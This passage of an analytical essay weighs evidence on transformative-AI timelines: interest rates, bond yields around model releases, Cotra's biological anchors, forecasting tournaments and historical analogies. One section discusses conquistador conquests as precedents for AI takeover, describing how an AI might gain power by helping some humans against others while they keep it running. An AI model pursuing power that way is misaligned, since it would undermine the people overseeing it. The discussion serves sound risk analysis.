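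In 2004, the forecasters made the opposite mistake. They had finally accepted the boom and expected it to continue, just as it was ending. Both times, they based their forecasts too closely on the recent past and missed the turning point. They may have done so again in February 2023, when they lowered their forecast in the first survey after ChatGPT's release.

Today's ordinary growth is weak evidence that AI won't matter. Suppose the chance of seeing ordinary growth now is 90% if a boom is a few years away and 95% if none is coming. Someone who thought a boom had a 50% chance should then lower that to 49% after seeing ordinary growth.

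Steady productivity figures aren't a sign that a boom is coming, either. American factories had steady figures in 1919, shortly before their productivity improved enormously. But *Lab vs. Life* also lists the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers as technologies that attracted great excitement and then mostly fizzled out, and productivity figures were steady before those disappointments too.

A small effect is easier to miss in the statistics than a large one. The 1996 figure was wrong by 1.9 points, which is more than most of the economists in Cunningham's collection expect AI to add to growth. An error of that size couldn't hide growth of 30% a year. The data are therefore good evidence that explosive growth hasn't begun, but we can't yet tell from them whether AI is adding half a point or nothing.

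### Investment booms

Some people expect AI to disappoint because companies are spending so much on it, and earlier spending booms ended in crashes. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko studied one of the largest of these booms, Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010). Investors had reliable figures showing that demand for rail travel would be too low for the profits they expected. They ignored the figures until the new lines opened, and many lost heavily.

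People went on using the railways after railway shares crashed. Likewise, internet shares crashed in 2000, but the productivity boom lasted until about 2004. A crash shows that investors paid too much, which can happen even when a technology is as useful as they hoped. AI would be more exposed in one respect, because its chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway track. If a crash stopped companies from replacing their chips, it could slow adoption as well as hurt shareholders.

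## What interest rates say about expected AI growth

Productivity figures cover only the past, but long-term interest rates also depend on what investors expect. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI within about 30 years, interest rates on long-term government bonds would already be high. They count AI as transformative if it raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone.

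Either prospect gives people a reason to save less. Someone who expects to be rich soon would rather spend money now, while they are poorer, and someone who expects to die soon has no use for savings. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest. The argument is about the *real* interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure the real rate fairly directly.

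Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, which would rise if investors expected either fast growth or extinction. Fast growth could raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits, and extinction would make the shares worthless.

### The formula

In its simplest form, the argument is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g + δ

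where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The curvature γ says how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and people will consume 10% more next year, a dollar next year is worth roughly 10% less to them than a dollar now. They will lend only if they get about 10% interest, plus something for their impatience.

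With impatience of 1%, a curvature of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, growth of 10% gives 11%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Going from 2% to 10% growth therefore adds eight percentage points to the rate, and would add sixteen with a curvature of 2. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point. Real rates in the data Chow and his co-authors used never went above 5%.

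These examples assume everyone is certain about future growth. If transformative AI is only a possibility, the effect is much smaller. The post's model gives these results for the 30-year real rate, as of the start of 2023.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
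| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The rise in the model's interest rate is close to the average yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. For example, a 12.9% chance each year, which adds up to a 50% chance within five years, raises the rate by 13 percentage points. Once transformative AI arrives, a bond is worth little to its owner, who is either dead or extremely rich, so its price depends mostly on the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive. For the same reason, the rate depends little on which of the two outcomes people expect. Raising the chance that the AI is deadly from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

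### The historical evidence

The formula is standard theory, but economists have had trouble finding the link between growth and real rates in data. Most earlier studies had to estimate real rates by guessing how much inflation people expected. In the academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same three economists used inflation-linked bonds, along with professional forecasts of inflation and growth from up to 89 countries.

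Real interest rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and they tended to rise when those forecasts rose. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a 0.53-point rise in real rates. At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to real rates. That is half the eight points a one-for-one relationship would give, but still a huge increase. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

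But the relationship is weak. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates and at most 10% of the variation in changes in those rates. The economists also left out cases where growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys, although they report that including these cases doesn't change the direction of the results. Applying these estimates to a jump in expected growth of eight points or more is a large extrapolation, like applying an elasticity estimated from ordinary factories to unlimited AI.

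The evidence on risk of death comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has observed how bond markets respond to a risk of human extinction.

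### What rates implied in 2022 and 2026

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The post's model gave 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, and 5.9% with the 45% chance by 2043. Even the lower estimate is above the actual rate, so the three-point difference between the estimates is more informative than either one. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the market was badly wrong. They were most confident that investors thought it very unlikely to arrive within ten years.

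That conclusion is reasonable for the last two rows of the table, but interest rates provide little evidence about the first. A 10% chance by 2043 would add half a percentage point, and the 30-year real rate rose four times as much during 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If AI expectations explained the whole 1.15-point rise since 2022, the rule of thumb would imply about a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years. Those expectations probably explain much less of the rise. Halperin thinks rates have risen since the pandemic mainly because central banks were fighting inflation.

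Halperin also thinks that borrowing to build data centres, such as Meta's bond of about $27 billion, is probably pushing rates up. This isn't evidence that investors expect explosive growth. In any large investment boom, companies that borrow heavily compete for savings and can drive up rates, and this would happen even if lenders expected AI to add only half a percentage point to growth. Government deficits also raise rates, because the government has to find buyers for more bonds. We can't separate these causes from the level of rates alone, but Halperin considers 10% growth so extreme that rates would be far higher if investors were confident of it. He thinks it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expect 5%.

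### Bond yields around model releases

Another way to isolate AI's effect on interest rates is to measure how bond yields move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The paper tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

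Bond yields fell after the AI releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern. Under the formula, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.04) but not for 30 (p = 0.13). They also split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and for these releases the result was significant in both windows. Yields didn't clearly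 move around the other 13.

The pattern held when the researchers excluded any single release or controlled for other economic news. But the S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, showed no clear response. That is a little surprising if investors learned something important about AI from the releases, though share prices are hard to interpret.

The blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of an earlier version under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now say that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, since yields moved, but that the meaning of the direction depends on the model. In a simple model with a curvature of 2, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction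 or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Either change lowers the model's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The first reading is hard to believe. It would mean that expected growth fell by a total of 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases, most of the normal US growth rate, during three years in which AI improved quickly. Andrews and Farboodi call these figures surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

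One possibility is that AI makes the owners of shares richer while the people who buy safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, whereas the simple formula would have raised it by nine points. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite. In that model, people compete to own AI labour before it arrives, and one-year rates climb to between 10% and 16%. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on what savers think they can do about it.

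In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't change around the release of new AI models.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely, but the study can't show that they did.

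### Whether traders have considered the scenario

The most popular objection in the comments on the original post, *AGI and the EMH*, was that bond traders may not have thought about how likely transformative AI is. If so, low rates don't mean that they considered the idea and rejected it. Others replied that AI was widely covered in the news and that people at the trading firm Jane Street read the same forums. But another commenter pointed out that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off.

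Commenters also argued over Covid. On 6 February 2020, two weeks before US shares began to crash, one was discussing with housemates what to stockpile. Another noted that the crash started just as several countries outside China were confirming outbreaks. That would mean investors reacted quickly to confirmed cases but not to arguments about what was coming. Interest rates might likewise respond to explosive growth only after growth had started to rise.

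Halperin answered some of these objections in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said that a price depends on the trader who is just undecided between buying and selling, not simply on the average of everyone's beliefs, and that people with strong, well-researched views tend to trade more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, expects interest rates to rise and had started a fund, reported to hold about $1.5 billion, to trade on his views about AI. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody in finance has thought about this issue. But private investors held around $17 trillion of US government bonds when the post was written, so a fund of that size can't do much to correct the price by itself.

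### Bets that take decades to pay off

Even traders who are sure that rates are too low may not bet on it. They could lose money for years before other traders agreed with them, and they would never collect if AI killed everyone first. Halperin accepts that markets are worse at pricing distant events. Four years before a US presidential election, candidates with almost no chance of winning can trade at implausibly high prices on prediction markets because few people want to tie up their money betting against them.

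The main reply is that traders can profit before transformative AI arrives, once other investors start to expect it. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose roughly 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. Paul Christiano has written about making a bet of this kind. Someone who thinks the world may end soon can also borrow cheaply now and spend the money, which benefits them even if market rates never rise.

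This makes rates better evidence against AI arriving in five years than in 30, as Halperin says. But profits from betting on higher rates would be poor evidence about AI. Someone who made that bet at the end of 2022 would probably have made money by March 2026, even if AI had nothing to do with the rise in rates.

### Who gets the gains and what they can buy

The formula uses average growth, but most people might not share in it. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. The original post replied that wealthy people count for more in financial markets, so their wish to spend early would affect rates more than other people's saving. It also argued that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit almost everyone, which is an assumption about politics as much as economics. Halperin later ranked inequality among the two or three best objections,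 though he still thought rates would rise.

He gave the same ranking to an objection about new goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. The economist Philip Trammell has worked out one reason this could matter. A rider in Genghis Khan's army who got richer could buy little except another horse, but people today can buy things that didn't exist then. If AI brings life-extending medicine, money could be worth more to people in the future even if they are much richer, so they would want to save for that medicine.

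Halperin replied that past growth also brought new goods, and real rates still tended to rise with it. He added that people in an economy growing 30% a year should be able to afford the medicine without having saved. The second reply is better, because the first relies on historical data that don't include anything like a sudden arrival of life extension. But the second assumes that ordinary people share in the growth, so it depends on the answer to the inequality objection.

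### How far to defer to the market

Even if traders have considered all this, the price reflects only what they believe. In Kokotajlo's terms, relying on it is a form of deference, not a reference class. Halperin is much more optimistic about transformative AI than the market seems to be, and has moved at least half of his research time to the economics of AI. The original post presents interest rates as one model to use alongside others.

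How much ordinary interest rates should change a forecast of transformative AI depends mostly on whether traders would see it coming. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and that rates have a 95% chance of being ordinary if it isn't coming in that time. If traders would probably see it coming, the chance of ordinary rates when it is on the way might be 20%, and the forecast should fall to 17%. If traders would probably miss it, that chance might be 80%, and the forecast should fall only to 46%.

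## Analogies from single cases: brains, conquest, horses and the bomb

Some claims about AI have no large set of past cases to test them against, so people compare AI with one memorable case. A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but it isn't enough to estimate a base rate.

### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

The human brain is our only example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power AI will need. The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

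The calculation starts with how much the brain computes. It has about 10^15 synapses, each passing on about one signal a second, and each signal counts as roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives 10^15 operations a second, though anything from 10^13 to 10^17 is plausible. A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). But training an AI takes far more computing than running it, and nobody knows what to count as the brain's training. Cotra used several yardsticks, called *biological anchors*, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarises her central estimates.

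| Yardstick | What it counts | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network | Training a network that computes as much per second as a brain | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

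The last 10% covers the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. To estimate evolution's total computation, Cotra multiplied about 10^20 animals by 10^5 operations a second each and by 10^16 seconds, treating every animal as a nematode worm. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

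Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power, because brains and computers use computation too differently. He compared it to expecting AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power a brain runs on. He also cited a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain at 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky argued that the computing AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, which can't be learned from biology.

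Alexander's parody of the method has a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too, once they are as big as the moon. The prediction fails because the moon's size isn't what keeps it in space. Computing power, however, does make AI more capable, and in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that AI's improvement since 2020 has come from it. The brain and AI therefore seem to share a mechanism, although this doesn't show which of Cotra's numbers is right.

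Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late, and Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower. She also said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. *Effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

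The growth rate of effective compute mattered more to the forecast than the brain-based estimate of how much compute AI needs. If effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12, that takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at the expected rate of 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at the actual rate. If the estimate of what AI needs is ten times too low, the date moves by less than two years at the expected rate and by about one year at the actual rate. The forecast went wrong mostly because of a number that was measured on AI, but on an easier task than the one Cotra wanted to predict.

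The forecaster John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got 2030 as the date for AGI. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but it doesn't confirm the yardsticks, because nobody yet knows how much computing AGI will take.

Alexander had said that the highest and lowest yardsticks cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging the yardsticks hid the problem, because if a method produces an estimate based on nematodes, we should distrust its other estimates too. I think this is too harsh on the model, since Cotra gave evolution only a tenth of the weight, but it is right that the extremes cancelling out is no evidence for the estimates in the middle.

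Forecasters have since found a better basis for their estimates. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete to estimate how much computing AI would need to replace programmers. Such measurements hardly existed in 2020, when forecasters had few starting points other than the brain.

### Small armies that conquered large states

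In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for AI Impacts in 2020, Kokotajlo challenged the idea that an AI could take over only if it began with more power than everyone else combined or grew much faster than everyone else. He described three conquests in which small forces took large territories within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced larger forces, but according to the post he had completed the plan by 1513.

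The invaders won by recruiting local people as well as by having better weapons. About 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, many of whom had their own reasons to defeat the Aztecs. An AI might likewise gain power by helping some people or governments against others, without ever being stronger than all of them together.

Critics reply that disease was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas, where smallpox killed people who had no immunity. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso, which is a good reply because the supposed cause was missing in his case. But Afonso captured ports, not an inland empire, so his success is weaker evidence that a small force can take over a whole state without an epidemic.

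A more important difference is that AI runs in data centres that people own and can switch off, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over the Spaniards. But Cortés depended on local people for nearly all his troops, and they kept helping him. The comparison is therefore most relevant if people would have reasons to keep an AI running even as it gained power over them. It is little help in judging an AI that its owners already distrust and can easily shut down.

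We can't estimate how likely a takeover is from these three cases, because Kokotajlo chose them for their success. Other expeditions failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, hoping to conquer it, and only four survived.

Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases didn't prove anything about AI. A companion post, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, lists predictions he made before reading more of the history, with a probability for each. He predicted that steel armour would prove the most important technology, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, with only 20% confidence in the exact order. Writing predictions down first makes it harder to fit the history to the argument. After reading several books, he wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

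### Working horses

People who expect AI to replace most human labour sometimes point to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in the early 1980s. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over most of their work.

Horses lost their jobs because their work became worth less than their upkeep. Suppose a horse costs $6 a day to feed and stable, and a tractor can do the same work for $4. A farmer will pay at most $4 for the horse's work, which doesn't cover its upkeep. Lowering the price of that work wouldn't help, because the horse would still cost $6 a day to keep. In the same way, if AI could do every job for less than a person needs to live on, wages alone could no longer support people.

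People can do many more kinds of work than horses can. When machines replaced human muscle, workers moved into jobs that needed judgement or language. The weak-link argument, applied to wages, implies that people can earn a good living from whatever work remains scarce. A reader commenting on Transformer, an AI news site, replied that AI is different because it also takes over analysis and language, the skills earlier workers could fall back on. That reply is convincing only if AI can do nearly all the remaining work, including physical work, because until then people can still move into other jobs.

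Unlike horses, people also own shares and houses, and they vote. If labour lost its value, governments could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. These differences matter a great deal for how people would live, but they wouldn't preserve demand for their work.

The history of horses also shows that steady employment can be weak evidence about the future. Railways replaced long-distance coaches in the 19th century, but the number of horses kept growing because they were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. Machines increased the demand for horses for decades before better machines ended it. So a long period in which AI and employment grow together would not show that workers are safe. But human employment has survived two centuries of new machines, a much longer record than that of horses, so the decline of horses doesn't show that workers will be replaced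 too.

### The Manhattan Project and arms control

The atomic bomb serves as a precedent for two claims about AI: that a government can win a race to build a decisive technology, and that rival powers can later agree to limit it. Fisher and Severini quote António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who said in 2023, while proposing international governance of AI, that scientists had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". They point out that his remark made experts sound far more united than they were.

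The Manhattan Project shows that a state can turn new physics into a weapon in about three years if it spends enough. At its height, the project cost about 0.5% of US output. Cotra used projects of this kind to argue that developers might eventually spend as much as 1% of a large country's output on training a single AI. The Manhattan Project also shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone. The Americans began partly because they feared a German bomb, but continued after learning in late 1944 that Germany was far from having one.

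In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project fails because of who funds each and why. The US government could have cancelled the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash. AI depends on heavy borrowing and on private investors who hope to get rich. Fortune (2026) puts projected spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2 to 3% of GDP, at least four times the Manhattan Project's share.

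This is a strong objection to using the project as a guide to how an AI race might stop, because so many people would now lose money if the race stopped. But governments have restricted profitable products before, including the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so private profit makes limits harder to impose but doesn't rule them out. The objection has little bearing on whether a government could build powerful AI quickly if it chose to.

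Nuclear arms control is a more encouraging case. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. But inspectors can track uranium and count missiles, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. Supporters of an AI treaty answer that inspectors could monitor chips and large data centres instead. That could work for training the most advanced models, which needs a lot of both, but it would do much less about models that people have already copied.

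### Do people choose analogies for their endings?

Tooze argues more broadly that when people are uncertain, they choose historical analogies because the endings reassure them, often without mentioning those endings. For example, fascism lost, and the nuclear arms race didn't end in nuclear war. People also talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks this leads us to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

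Tooze's charge that analogies reassure fits some arguments about AI, such as the suggestion that we can control it because people controlled coerced populations. But Tooze gives only a handful of examples and doesn't count how often analogies reassure. Conquest and horses are both popular comparisons in debates about AI, and in both the side that represents humans fares badly. A writer in Fortune compares AI spending with the railway boom before the crash of 1873 and says of such numbers, "They did not end well."

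People probably also start from the conclusion when they choose alarming analogies. Someone who wants to warn about AI can cite Cortés and leave out Narváez, and someone who wants to reassure can cite the missile treaties and leave out the talks that failed. Alarming cases do have one advantage, because a single disaster refutes the claim that disaster is impossible.

A bad motive doesn't make an analogy wrong, either. The nuclear arms race may be a good or bad guide to AI, whether or not we find its ending comforting. If AI really is new, that is a reason to be less certain, but not to expect the worst. Tooze himself describes AI through older stories, calling it a mixture of *Dr Strangelove*, *Wall Street*'s Gordon Gekko and *The Big Short*.

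### Structured analogies

One remedy is to make people consider several cases before they draw a conclusion. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method for doing this. Green, in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, gives the steps:

1. Experts list as many similar past cases as they can.
2. They rate how similar each case is to the new situation.
3. They match the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation.
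4. An administrator turns their answers into a forecast.

Since the administrator makes the forecast, an expert can't list several cases and then base the forecast on a favourite. But experts usually know how their cases ended, so they can still list the ones that suit them.

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together did not make the experts' predictions more accurate.

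The 60% figure doesn't prove that listing more analogies makes people more accurate, because experts who can think of several may know more about the conflict. But expertise alone seems to help little here. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and the experts' unaided forecasts were again little better than chance. Thinking hard about each side's position doesn't help much either. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports that experts who did so were right 31% of the time and novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing.

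In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, having people role-play a conflict gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies and about a third for game theorists. Forecasters could also role-play negotiations over AI, but acting out the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet would be much harder.

Arms control is the best of the four cases for trying out the method, because it also concerns decisions by parties in conflict. Suppose an expert wants to predict what will happen if rival powers negotiate limits on advanced AI. The example below uses real outcomes but invented ratings.

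| Earlier negotiation | Similarity to AI (0–10) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | 7 | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | 7 | Agreement, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| US and Soviet nuclear missiles, 1972 | 5 | Limits that both sides mostly kept |
| Battleships, 1922 | 4 | Limits that mostly held for over a decade |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone, 1987 | 2 | Limits that countries have mostly kept |

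Biological weapons get a high rating because, like AI, they come from research with many peaceful uses and are hard for inspectors to find. Ozone gets a low one because companies could switch to other chemicals, and no country gained military power by cheating.

Dividing each outcome's rating by the total of 25 gives a simple forecast, with a 28% chance (7/25) of no agreement, 28% of an agreement that someone secretly breaks, and 44% of limits that mostly hold. Someone who considered only one case would have predicted failure from the 1946 talks or success from the missile treaties.

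The answer still depends heavily on which cases are on the list. If the expert drops battleships and ozone as too unlike AI, the chance that limits mostly hold falls from 44% to 26%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because people remember successful treaties more easily than talks that produced no agreement.

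## How forecasts that lean on history have scored

Green and Armstrong could score their experts because the eight conflicts had already ended. Most forecasts about AI concern later decades, but some short-range ones can now be scored, including some by people who disagree about how much AI will change the economy.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Participants had to explain their reasoning and could win rewards for good explanations. They could also win rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to learn that group's best arguments.

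One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15%, about four times its recent average rate, in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance at first and 2.5% after the debate, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity.

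The experts' 25% is unreliable because very few AI experts answered the growth question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the tournament with a survey that many participants filled in afterwards, without rewards or discussion. The table gives each group's median chance of growth above 15% before 2100, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Tournament | Survey afterwards |
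|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

In the larger sample, the AI experts' median was close to the superforecasters'. But the same survey included a question about growth above 15% by 2070, this time described as "transformative AI", and the 23 AI experts gave it a 15% chance. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so some of them were probably reacting to the wording. The tournament is good evidence that superforecasters thought very fast growth unlikely, but weak evidence of how much AI experts disagreed with them.

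### Why debate changed so few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. This time the question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not whether it would speed up growth. Each participant spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to that side's satisfaction. The two sides did not converge. The institute gives the worried group's forecast as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%.

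The Asterisk essay offers an explanation. It is almost certainly by Matt Clancy, since the writer is a sceptic who took part in the 2023 Asterisk debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. Clancy thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives readers little reason to change their minds. Their forecasts still depend mostly on their starting beliefs, which come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it directly about AI.

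Probability theory supports part of this. Suppose two people put the chance of fast growth at 5% and 25%, then hear an argument that is 1.5 times as likely to be available if fast growth is coming as if it isn't. They should move to about 7% and 33%, which leaves them nearly as far apart as before in relative terms. If the evidence were 100 times as likely, they should move to 84% and 97%, and would mostly agree. Reasonable people can therefore still disagree after a debate when the evidence is weak.

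If Clancy is right, evidence from other fields influences everyone's forecasts, even if they never mention it. But unstated evidence is hard to check. For example, a sceptic who has watched many promising technologies disappoint may never have listed them or asked whether AI would fail for the same reasons.

Weak arguments can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters did change their forecasts, and going from 5% to 2.5% halves the probability. They may have persuaded one another. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates of when advanced AI will arrive shrank by 38% during the tournament. Among AI experts the spread grew by 35%, although only nine of them answered. The groups may also have differed from the start because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI experts.

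### The tournament's first results

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
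| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the rest. If we treat them as a single result by taking the geometric average of their four ratios, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

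Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A forecaster who assumed new technologies usually disappoint would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both, so their better result on AI doesn't show that experts are generally right about their own field.

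Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the rule that extended the trend.

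The participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought a disaster was by 2100, so a good short-range record has so far been little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

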